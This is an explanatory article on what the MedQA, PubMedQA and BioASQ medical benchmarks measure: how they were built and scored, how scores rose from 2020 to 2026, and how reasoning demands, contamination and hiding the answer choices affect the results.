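# What MedQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ scores measure, and how contamination and answer format change them

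## What are MedQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ, and how are they scored?

MedQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ are sets of medical and biomedical questions that researchers use as benchmarks to compare language models. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. PubMedQA gives the abstract of a published study and asks a question to be answered yes, no or maybe. BioASQ is a yearly competition in which computer systems search the biomedical literature and answer questions written by experts. All three first appeared between 2013 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and their makers designed them for much weaker programs. Developers now quote the scores as evidence of a model's medical knowledge and its ability to reason about patients.

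### MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions for the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, the simplified Chinese part 34,251 and the traditional Chinese part 14,123. A MedQA score reported without naming the part is nearly always for the English one, which many papers call MedQA-USMLE after the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE).

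Jin and colleagues took MedQA's Taiwanese questions from the official exam website, but they scraped the English ones from three exam-preparation sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They describe the whole collection as a mixture of real exam questions and mock tests. MedQA also pools questions from the USMLE's three separate steps, as Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* A score of 90% on MedQA is therefore a good result on exam-style practice questions rather than on the USMLE itself.

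In a sample of 100 English MedQA questions, Jin and colleagues found that 98 described a patient and two asked for a single fact. In the simplified Chinese part, only 25 of 100 described a patient. The English stems (the text before the answer choices) average about 117 words, and the choices average three or four words each.

After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues split the questions at random. The English set has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development (tuning), and 1,273 for testing. Developers should use the test questions only for scoring, and published scores refer to these. Because the split was random, the training and test questions come from the same three websites and are phrased similarly, which may give some help to a model trained on the training questions.

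The number of choices differs between versions. For copyright reasons Jin and colleagues shuffled the choices and deleted one wrong choice at random from each US and mainland Chinese question. That left the correct answer and three distractors, as test writers call wrong choices that look plausible. Several examples in the paper still have five choices, and both versions are in circulation. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With *n* choices, its expected accuracy is

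accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

With *k* at 47%, the model scores about 60% on four choices and 58% on five. With *k* at 93%, the two scores are 94.8% and 94.4%. The missing distractor thus flatters weak models a little and strong ones hardly at all. (Real models seldom guess blindly, since they can often rule out a choice or two, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

In the original MedQA task, Jin and colleagues supplied 18 English medical textbooks, which a system had to search for relevant passages before it chose an answer. Two doctors judged that the books held enough evidence for 88 of 100 sampled questions, but the systems failed at the search. For 68 of 100 questions, the top 25 passages contained nothing useful. Today, a model usually receives only the question and the answer choices, so it must rely on medical knowledge from training. The questions have stayed the same since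 2020, but they now test what a model knows and how well it uses that knowledge instead of how well it searches and reads.

### PubMedQA and BioASQ

PubMedQA depends more on reading comprehension. *PubMedQA* (Qiao Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions and whose abstracts end with the answer. The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion. One item asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to the abstract, 16% of patients on statins developed it, against 33% of the others, and the dataset lists "yes" as the correct answer.

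*An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering competition* (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015) describes the first BioASQ round, held in 2013. A team of biomedical experts from around Europe wrote the questions and reference answers. In the first phase of the question-answering task, a system had to find relevant articles and passages. In the second, the organisers provided material the experts had selected, and the system returned an "exact" answer (a yes or no, a name or a list of names, depending on the question) and an "ideal" answer, a summary of at most 200 words. That round had 282 test questions. *BioASQ Synergy* (2024) describes the later rounds as five batches a year, each with about 100 new questions. Readers therefore need to know the year, phase and question type to interpret a BioASQ score.

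| | MedQA (English) | PubMedQA | BioASQ (question answering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Exam-preparation websites | Titles of research articles | Biomedical experts |
| What the model sees | Stem and four or five choices | Title and abstract without its conclusion | A question, and in the second phase also relevant articles and passages |
| What it must return | One choice | Yes, no or maybe | Documents and passages, then an exact answer and a short summary |
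| Test size | 1,273 | 500 | 282 in 2013; later about 500 a year |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Accuracy and macro-F1 | Ranking measures for search; accuracy or F1 for exact answers; expert grades for summaries |

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so in PubMedQA the rare "maybe" counts as much as the common "yes".

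### From a MedQA question to a mark

One question in Jin and colleagues' paper describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex with a new partner while travelling. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture is negative. The choices for the most likely cause are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer marked correct is A.

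Liévin and colleagues used two methods to get a letter out of a model. In the direct method, the prompt gives the stem and the choices and ends with "among A through D, the answer is", so that the model continues with the letter. The other method uses two prompts. The first ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes an explanation, called a chain of thought. The second adds that explanation to the question and asks for the letter. The explanation is not graded. In both methods, a script compares the letter with the answer key, and the score is the number of matches divided by 1,273.

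Scoring errors can occur even when grading only compares letters. In early trials of *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, some correct answers were marked wrong because the model had ignored the requested format. Small models and models with extra medical training ignored the format more often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a concise answer. The revised grading script accepts the letter, the exact text of the choice, or both. It also removes leftover reasoning text, ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, and tries to handle negation, so that an answer that mentions A only to reject it doesn't count as A. Two laboratories with different scripts can therefore publish different scores for the same model, and a strict script lowers the scores of models that often ignore the format, even when their answers are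 correct.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The best system Jin and colleagues tried on the English questions in 2020 scored 36.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was a version of BERT, an early type of language model, further trained on biomedical articles and the MedQA training split. A simple text search, which picked the choice that best matched the textbooks, scored 36.1%.

By 2022 the best fine-tuned model on MedQA was PubMedGPT, a model for biomedical text, at 50.3%. Fine-tuned models are given further training on a particular subject or task. General models overtook PubMedGPT within weeks. Liévin and colleagues got 60.2% from Codex, which OpenAI had trained on text and computer code, and *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for the much larger Flan-PaLM. The journal version of Liévin and colleagues' paper (2024)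 lists GPT-4 at 86.1% for 2023. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported up to 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which added medical fine-tuning to a new general model from Google.

The best scores are now higher. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place with 94.7%, or 1,205 of the 1,273 questions. At least one report from 2026 gives a perfect score. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small by current standards with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 91.9%, beating both leaders of 2023. The weakest of the fourteen, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.5%, about level with Flan-PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. MedQA is still not easy for every model, though. The mean was 78.4% across the 61 models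 that Warner and colleagues tested, many of them small.

The models in this series were tested under different conditions. The 2020 system was trained on MedQA's training split and read textbook passages. Codex was given five worked examples before each question and answered it 100 times, and the majority answer counted. With a single answer per question, it scored 56.2%. Med-PaLM 2 used a special procedure to combine several answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model the same prompt. These differences can easily account for gaps of three or four points between neighbouring entries, but they don't cast doubt on the rise from 37% to 95%.

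Two human reference points usually accompany these scores. The first is a pass mark of 60%. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, took it from the USMLE website, which says that candidates must answer approximately 60 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and that the threshold varies from year to year. The mark is therefore rough, and it applies to a different set of questions. Liévin and colleagues wrote that Codex had reached the passing score with 60.2%, which is two or three questions above 60%.

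The second figure, an expert score of 87%, is the one a model must exceed to be called "above expert level on MedQA", but it is less well supported. Jin and colleagues, who introduced MedQA, gave no human score because results vary too much, with the best medical students getting nearly full marks and the worst failing. The 87% appears in the tables of Liévin and colleagues, and Nananukul and Kejriwal took it from there. In the appendix to the 2022 version of their paper, Liévin and colleagues give the same 87% for a second set of USMLE questions, which belongs to MMLU, a broad test of many school and professional subjects. Doctors would probably not score the same on both sets, since they differ in difficulty. Codex got about 70% on the MMLU questions and about 56% on MedQA. The 87% therefore probably represents a strong result on the licensing exam in general, and there is no sign that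 anyone measured it on MedQA's 1,273 test questions.

### Four routes to a correct answer

A score of 95% doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. In the case of the man with painful urination, a model might infer the diagnosis from the findings: white blood cells suggest inflammation, the negative culture makes the usual bacteria less likely, and the recent exposure makes a sexually transmitted organism likely. Or it might recall an association between unprotected sex, painful urination and chlamydia, without weighing the other findings.

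A model could also reach the correct answer by elimination. Only two of the four choices are sexually transmitted infections, and one of these, syphilis, typically begins with a sore, which the stem rules out. The model could therefore choose A even if it would never have named chlamydia unprompted. Finally, the model may remember the question, which has been public since 2020 in a paper that prints the correct choice in bold.

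A model gets the same mark whether it infers the answer, recalls it, uses the answer choices or remembers the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal make the same point with three routes, because they group inference and recall together. Those two do overlap, since nobody can reason about a urine test without knowing what white blood cells in urine mean, and an experienced doctor recognises many cases at a glance. Using the choices is a legitimate exam skill, but a doctor seeing a patient in a clinic has no list of four options. Researchers use the term "shortcut" when some feature of a question leads to the keyed answer without the knowledge or inference the question is meant to test. "Contamination" is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data.

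Liévin and colleagues made an early attempt to check a model's reasoning as well as its chosen answer. A doctor on their team read 50 explanations that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had written for USMLE questions, and noted whether each one reasoned soundly, recalled correct knowledge and understood the question. Of the 16 explanations that led to the correct choice, 15 contained at least one correct reasoning step, which is evidence that the model was doing more than guessing. But two also contained a faulty step, and four showed wrong or missing knowledge. Of the 34 that led to a wrong choice, 20 still had a correct reasoning step and 22 recalled a relevant fact correctly. In another example, about a boy with sickle cell disease, the model named the wrong disease but chose the right type of mutation, so a scoring script would have marked its answer correct.

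This evidence comes from one reader, a small sample and a model that is long out of date. In principle, a written explanation also need not describe the process that produced the answer letter, and this applies to newer models too.

The wider problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The claims made for MedQA are broad. Liévin and colleagues, for instance, write that such datasets make it possible to assess specialised knowledge, advanced reasoning and reading comprehension in realistic clinical scenarios. A licensing exam can support some of these claims about human candidates because they have spent years in medical training, much of it with patients, and cannot have memorised a large part of the internet. A pass adds to what their teachers already know about them. A language model has had no such training and may have memorised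 a large part of the internet, so the exam's validity for people does not automatically extend to models.

Experiments can test whether a high score carries over beyond the benchmark by removing one possible source of correct answers at a time. A tester can hide the choices, change a detail in the stem so that a different answer becomes correct, or write new questions that cannot have been in any model's training data. If a high score comes from inference, it should mostly hold under these changes, and models with higher scores should also do better on actual clinical tasks. A drop is hard to interpret because it can mean either that the removed source had been supplying correct answers or that the altered test is simply harder, as an exam without answer choices would be for a doctor.

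## How many of the questions call for reasoning rather than recall?

A high score can be evidence of reasoning only if the questions require some. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions that do and questions that don't. One asks which element causes blind staggers, a disease of livestock, and answering it requires only recall. Another asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. To answer it, one has to infer from his symptoms and the setting that a pesticide has probably poisoned him, and then recall the antidote.

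### Sorting the questions

Thapa and colleagues sorted 12,609 questions from eleven benchmarks into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" ones. They used a classifier, a small language model that they trained on about 2,250 labelled questions from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions. It put 32.8% of all the questions in the reasoning-heavy group, but the share varied enormously between benchmarks. (BioASQ was not among them.)

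| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four choices | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA, English test split | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| All eleven | 12,609 | 32.8% |

MedMCQA, a set of short questions from Indian medical entrance exams, makes up a third of the pool and lowers the average. Nearly all MedQA questions describe a patient, but only about two thirds call for reasoning, because the description doesn't always leave much to infer. One knowledge-heavy example describes a boy with Klippel-Feil syndrome and a raised shoulder blade. The question names the syndrome and asks which shoulder movement will be most limited.

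The classifier used to estimate these shares matched the existing label on 81 of 100 held-out questions, half reasoning and half recall. A medical expert matched it on 79 of the same questions, so the distinction is partly a matter of opinion. A rule based only on word count got 72% right, which suggests that the classifier may sometimes label a question as reasoning because it is long.

Thapa and colleagues call the labels expert annotations, but Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), who made the benchmark, explain in *MedXpertQA* that GPT-4o assigned them using expert-written answers and explanations. Human experts then reviewed a sample and found about 4% of the labels wrong, whereas Thapa and colleagues' expert, who labelled questions from scratch, disagreed with 21%. Reviewers probably accept some plausible labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

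An error rate of 19% matters for the MedQA figure. Suppose that the classifier misfiles 19% of each kind of question. If the true share of reasoning questions is *p*, it will report

reported share = 0.81*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*)

MedQA's reported share of 65.4% then corresponds to a true share of about 75%. The same formula gives a negative share for PubMedQA, so the errors can't be spread evenly over the benchmarks. The 75% therefore only indicates how far off the MedQA figure could be.

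The labels describe what a question requires of a human reader with ordinary training, and a better classifier would not change that. A model whose training text included hundreds of patients with contracted pupils and wheezing may be able to answer the question about the mechanic by recall too.

### Do models do worse on the reasoning questions?

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions.

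| Model | Type | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | General | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | Medical | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Medical | 56.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 48.4% | 36.0% |

When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, it scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 40.7% on the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is the same model with additional medical training, did no better on knowledge and four points better on reasoning. The training appears to add about nine points on both parts if the original Llama is not asked to reason step by step.

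The gap between the two columns looks like a weakness in reasoning, and Thapa and colleagues read it that way. Much of it may come from the mixture of benchmarks instead. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. It is hard throughout, because Zuo and colleagues discarded questions that leading models could answer reliably and gave the remaining ones ten choices. They report that GPT-4o got 30.6% of its reasoning questions right and 29.5% of the others. Removing MedXpertQA from both groups gives, for GPT-4o,

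reasoning-heavy: (58.5 − 0.404 × 30.6) / 0.596 ≈ 77%

knowledge-heavy: (73.0 − 0.092 × 29.5) / 0.908 ≈ 77%

The gap between reasoning and knowledge scores disappears. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives about 82% on reasoning and 79% on knowledge. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two papers, and the remaining benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the need for reasoning lowers scores by 11 or 15 points.

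Comparing questions from a single source is fairer. In *MediQAl* (2026), Bazoge had GPT-4o sort 32,603 questions from French medical exams in a similar way, and a manual review of 858 found 8.4% mislabelled. Across all models and question formats, scores were on average 5.1 points lower on the reasoning questions. On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o scored 65.0% on recall and understanding and 54.6% on reasoning. o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 74.8% and 70.6%. People also show a small gap. On MedXpertQA's text questions, students and trainees preparing for licensing exams got 41.7% of the reasoning questions right and 45.4% of the others.

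If the labels separate reasoning from recall, extra reasoning should help most on the questions labelled as reasoning. Bazoge's results fit this, since moving from GPT-4o to o3 added 16 points on reasoning questions and 10 on the rest. But writing out its steps helped Llama 3.1 8B more on knowledge-heavy questions (8.5 points) than on reasoning-heavy ones (4.7 points). One explanation is that writing out steps also helps a model retrieve facts. These results don't settle whether Thapa and colleagues are right that recent gains on medical benchmarks come mostly from better recall.

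### Abduction, deduction and induction

"Reasoning" covers several kinds of inference. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) tested 77 models and labelled 150 questions by hand by the kind of inference each one requires.

Abduction is inferring the explanation that best accounts for a set of observations. In one question, a nine-year-old girl has her third serious infection in ten weeks. She had none in early childhood, and her father has noticed that she doesn't fall ill while he is looking after her. The best explanation among the choices is that someone, presumably her mother, is deliberately infecting her.

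Deduction applies a general rule to a particular case. For example, a driver has bruises on his abdomen after a crash, but his blood pressure and pulse are normal. The rule is that stable patients with such injuries should have a CT scan, and unstable ones may need a bedside ultrasound. The driver is stable, so he should have a CT scan.

Induction draws a general conclusion from particular observations. For example, one question is whether a severity score is a reliable marker for sorting patients by risk. In a study of 85 emergency surgery patients, 32% died. The score predicted 34% mortality when calculated before surgery and 50% when calculated on admission to intensive care. The answer key has "yes", on the grounds that the score works if doctors calculate it before the operation.

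Many exam questions combine abduction and deduction. In one, a baby has jaundice, cataracts and an enlarged liver, and the reader must say what would have prevented the symptoms. This requires inferring galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk, then applying the rule that such babies need a soy-based formula. Merenda and colleagues labelled 50 questions as this mixed type, 25 as abduction, 25 as deduction and 50 as induction.

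Two linguists repeated the labelling, and agreement was respectable, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But their guidelines tied each label to a type of task, for example abduction to questions about the most likely diagnosis. The agreement therefore shows that the linguists could recognise the tasks, but not whether a doctor or model answering the questions uses the labelled type of inference.

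All 50 induction questions come from PubMedQA, where Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled almost no questions as reasoning. The two papers clearly use "reasoning" in different senses. The classifier was trained on exam questions, which require the reader to supply the medical facts. In PubMedQA, an abstract supplies the facts and the reader has to work out what follows from them, so the 4.2% in the table above deserves little weight.

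OpenAI's o3 was the only model to get more than half of the questions right on abduction, deduction and the mixed type. Every model did badly on induction, but all 50 induction questions came from one dataset, so the low scores may reflect those questions rather than a general weakness at induction. This is too little evidence for Merenda and colleagues' claim that the weakness is an intrinsic limitation of language models. The groups are also small. With 25 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

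The way the questions were selected is a bigger problem. Most came from MedAgentsBench, a collection of hard subsets of existing benchmarks, which kept questions that fewer than half of the tested systems had answered correctly. On its 100 MedQA questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16%, compared with 23% for random guessing. On its PubMedQA questions, even o3 scored 23%, compared with 30% for guessing. Such low scores are to be expected on questions chosen because they mislead models, and they are weak evidence about performance on the full benchmarks. This kind of selection also tends to pick out questions with doubtful answer keys. In one of Merenda and colleagues' examples of failed abduction, o3 diagnosed an acute leukaemia where the key has a chronic one in its acute phase, but they write that the symptoms and laboratory results barely distinguish the two.

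Some of the lowest scores probably occurred because models ran out of space before giving an answer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model, got 3.7% on questions with three choices, where random guessing would get about 33%. Merenda and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Bazoge allowed 8,192 and found that several openly available reasoning models still reached the limit before finishing.

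### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

Another way to study what questions demand is to compare who gets them wrong. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave models the 839 valid questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, making 12 configurations. The best scored 94.8%.

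For 828 questions, García-Hidalgo and colleagues could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40. A modest value is partly unavoidable, because 81% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 configurations and so can't be ranked by how hard the models found them. The researchers therefore simulated results assuming that people and models find the same questions hard and that the models are better by a fixed amount. Even with so many questions that every configuration got right, the simulation gave a correlation of 0.63. It also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147.

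The questions seem to test models and people differently. When a human candidate answers the hard questions correctly, an examiner can usually assume that the candidate could also answer the easier ones. That assumption is weaker for a model if different questions are hard for it.

A correlation of 0.40 is compatible both with a model that reasons and with one that has memorised earlier exams. A question about a rare side effect of an old drug is hard for candidates who never learned it and easy for a model trained on most of the pharmacological literature. Even a model that reasoned flawlessly would therefore rank the questions by difficulty differently from candidates if it remembered far more than any of them, and so would a model that had memorised earlier exams.

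García-Hidalgo and colleagues also looked for crude shortcuts. They trained a classifier without medical knowledge on eleven surface features, such as the length and position of each choice, absolute words and overlap with the stem. It picked the correct choice 34.4% of the time, against 25% for chance. Always picking the longest choice gave 34.6%, so the classifier had found little beyond exam writers' tendency to make the correct choice longer. The models scored 93.2% on questions the classifier solved and 91.7% on the others, with no clear difference after accounting for how hard people found the questions. Such cues can't explain scores near 95%, although the choices can help a model in subtler ways.

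### What the models write

The most direct evidence of reasoning is the explanations that models write. In the 50 InstructGPT explanations that a doctor checked for Liévin and colleagues, sound and faulty steps were often mixed, and almost half of the explanations that led to a wrong choice never narrowed the options down to one. Explaining first also made almost no difference to InstructGPT's MedQA score, which was 46.0% when it answered directly and 46.1% on average when it explained itself first. In 2022, then, a model could produce real steps of medical inference without scoring any better for it.

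Later explanations look much better. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had Claude Opus label 238 explanations that GPT-5.2 had written for correct answers, and it found false statements in only two. It classified 59% of the explanations as factual recall, 35% as clinical reasoning and 5% as elimination. On the medical exam alone, 62% were clinical reasoning. That is close to the share of MedQA questions that Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled reasoning-heavy, though the 62% describes explanations rather than questions. A second Claude model agreed moderately well on the type of reasoning (a kappa of 0.65), but no clinician checked the labels.

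Even a flawless explanation is weak proof of how a model reached its answer, since the model can pick an answer first and justify it afterward. Medbullets, one of the source websites for MedQA, publishes a doctor's explanation with each question, so a model that has memorized the question may have memorized the explanation too. García-Hidalgo and colleagues likewise caution that the process inside the model can't be verified from a "faithful" label in their audit.

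We learn more about a model's reasoning by interfering with it than by reading it. Thapa and colleagues began each model's answer with a sentence that proposed a wrong choice, expressed some doubt and ended with a promise to reconsider. The accuracy of MedReason-8B, a medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Its answers depended strongly on what it had apparently already written, but it usually failed to correct the error by reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 71.7% to 68.0%, and o4-mini stayed at 74%. These two models may have worked through the problem again, or they may have recalled the answer too reliably for the suggestion to matter.

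Training can also make a model more resistant to wrong suggestions. When Thapa and colleagues added wrong suggestions to about a quarter of a Llama model's training examples, the drop in its score on this test shrank from 10.8 points to 2.8, while its ordinary score rose by only half a point. Some of the resilience of stronger models could therefore come from having learned to discount the first suggestion.

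## How much of a MedQA score comes from seeing the answer choices?

Another way to interfere with a model's reasoning is to hide the answer choices and have it write the answer itself, a format called free response. In a 2026 test of twelve models, MedQA scores fell by an average of 29 points under this format. Part of the fall reflects the loss of help that the models had been getting from the choices. The rest arises because free response is a harder test and its marking is less reliable.

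### How a list of four helps

The question about the 27-year-old man with painful urination shows how much seeing the answer choices can help. A doctor who read only the stem would think of two common sexually transmitted causes, chlamydia and gonorrhoea. The negative urine culture doesn't distinguish between them, because the gonorrhoea bacterium seldom grows in a routine culture. But the four choices are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, so a test-taker can rule out gonorrhoea.

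Suppose the correct diagnosis is chlamydia, and a model assigns a probability of 50% to gonorrhoea, 40% to chlamydia, 1% to syphilis and 9% to everything else combined. In free response it answers "gonorrhoea" and gets no mark. If it is instead shown four choices that include chlamydia but not gonorrhoea, it picks chlamydia, which it rates far above the other three, and gets the mark even though its first diagnosis was wrong.

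The list of answer choices can also help a model that has not produced a diagnosis, because the model can eliminate choices or recognise the name of a rare disease. The list also shows how specific the answer must be, such as whether "a bacterial infection" is enough or the species is required.

The wording of the choices can also hint at the correct answer, although the crude cues that García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested, such as length, were of little help in identifying it.

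Language models sometimes favour a particular letter, so their answers can change when a tester reorders the choices. This preference can hardly inflate a MedQA score. Jin and colleagues shuffled the choices, so the correct answers should fall about equally often on A, B, C and D. A model that picks B whenever it is uncertain gets about a quarter of those questions right, the same as random guessing. If the preference overrides a correct answer the model would otherwise have chosen, it loses marks. Letter preferences therefore make scores less stable and perhaps a little too low.

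The simplest estimate of what the choices contribute comes from the formula for blind guessing. If *k* is again the share of answers that a model knows, then with four choices

observed score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

If free response measured *k* perfectly and models did nothing cleverer than guess, this formula would predict the multiple-choice score from the free-response score.

### Twelve models with and without choices

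Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on the same 3,076 questions in both formats. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google). Because OpenAI and Qwen don't disclose the size of their larger models, the researchers added one openly available model of known size from each. The questions were MedQA's 1,273 test questions, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. Every model received the same prompts and ran at a temperature of zero, which makes it choose the most probable next token at each step.

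In the multiple-choice part, the models saw each question with its choices. In the free-response part, they saw only the stem. Nananukul and Kejriwal left PubMedQA out of this part, because its answers are always yes, no or maybe and hiding them changes little. That left 2,576 questions. (In a third part, the models saw only the choices and tried to write the hidden question, as an indirect sign of earlier exposure.)

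Free-text answers need a marker who can recognise a correct answer in different words. Nananukul and Kejriwal used an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether an answer matches the answer key. They chose Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the fourteen models. They gave it the question, the text of the correct choice without its letter, and the model's answer, and it returned a verdict with a short reason.

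For the twelve main models, the mean score fell from 82.3% with the answer choices to 50.9% without them. Every model did worse without the choices, by between 24 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 40 points (MedGemma 4B). The two models with the largest falls were both medically trained. The mean fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets.

Blind guessing explains less than half of the difference. If the models knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed on the rest, they would score 63.2% with the choices, and they scored 82.3%. The same calculation for MedQA alone gives these results for seven of the models and for the mean of all twelve:

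| Model | Free response | Multiple choice, predicted from guessing | Multiple choice, actual | Share of missed questions recovered with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.5% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 70.2% | 77.7% | 94.7% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.1% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 82% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 65.6% | 74.2% | 88.8% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62.0% | 71.5% | 85.3% | 61% |
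| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.2% | 66.4% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 51.3% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Mean of twelve | 59.3% | 69.5% | 88.0% | 71% |

The last column assumes that if a model gets a question right without the choices, it also gets it right with them. Under that assumption, the models on average chose correctly on about 71% of the questions they had missed in free response. Blind guessing would give 25%, and narrowing every question down to two choices and then guessing would give 50%. So on many of these questions, the models must have been able to pick out the right answer once they saw it.

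The choices seem to help largely by ruling out mistakes that a model would make without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that 3,892 free-text answers repeated the correct choice word for word and 482 repeated a wrong one, or about 25% of the answers the judge accepted and 3% of those it rejected. If models use the exam's wording about as often for a wrong choice as for the right one, only about one in eight wrong answers was a distractor from the list, and the rest were answers the exam didn't offer, like gonorrhoea in the example above. This estimate is rough because some wording is easier to reproduce than other wording.

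Removing the choices also changes how models compare. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tie on MedQA with the choices but are six points apart without them. Qwen 3.5 9B beats Mistral Large 3 by three points with the choices and trails it by ten without them.

Across the 2,576 questions, the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 10.1 points in multiple choice and 13.4 points in free response. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. Guessing alone could narrow the gap this much. With four choices, the formula shrinks any difference in *k* by a quarter, and three quarters of 13.4 is 10.1. The narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that smaller models are better at exploiting the choices.

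### How fair is the free-response test?

Scores could have fallen for several reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. If they did, the 31-point fall would overstate how much the answer choices help.

Some questions have no single correct answer once the choices are removed. One MedMCQA question in the set reads, in full, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". The stem doesn't indicate which true statement about this milk tooth the examiner had in mind. Another asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the answer key lists CRISPR. GPT-OSS 20B wrote "CRISPR-Cas9", which the judge accepted. TALENs, an older gene-editing tool, would have been equally correct but would probably have been marked wrong.

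MedQA has less of this problem. Most of its stems describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a cause or a treatment, and a question such as "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" works well enough without a list. This may be one reason the mean fell less on MedQA (29 points) than on MedMCQA (36 points). But some MedQA questions also have more than one defensible answer. If a stem asks for the best next step, a doctor might reasonably order a blood test before the scan in the answer key. A multiple-choice examiner can avoid this difficulty by leaving the blood test off the list.

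The judge could also have been too strict, so Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 25 of its acceptances and 25 of its rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts and called the other borderline. In that case, the judge had accepted the model's answer of "DNA damage" where the answer key had breaks in double-stranded DNA. This suggests that the judge was, if anything, a little lenient.

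However, the reviewer checked only 50 verdicts. None of the 25 rejections was wrong, but the true error rate among rejections could still be as high as about 11%. About 49% of all answers were rejected, so correcting that many errors would raise the mean free-response score from 50.9% to about 56%, which would still leave a fall of 26 points. The check is also weaker than 49 out of 50 suggests, because the reviewer is not a doctor of human medicine and saw the judge's verdict and reason before rating them. The reviewer also read each answer alongside a single key, which makes it easy to overlook a different answer that a specialist would accept.

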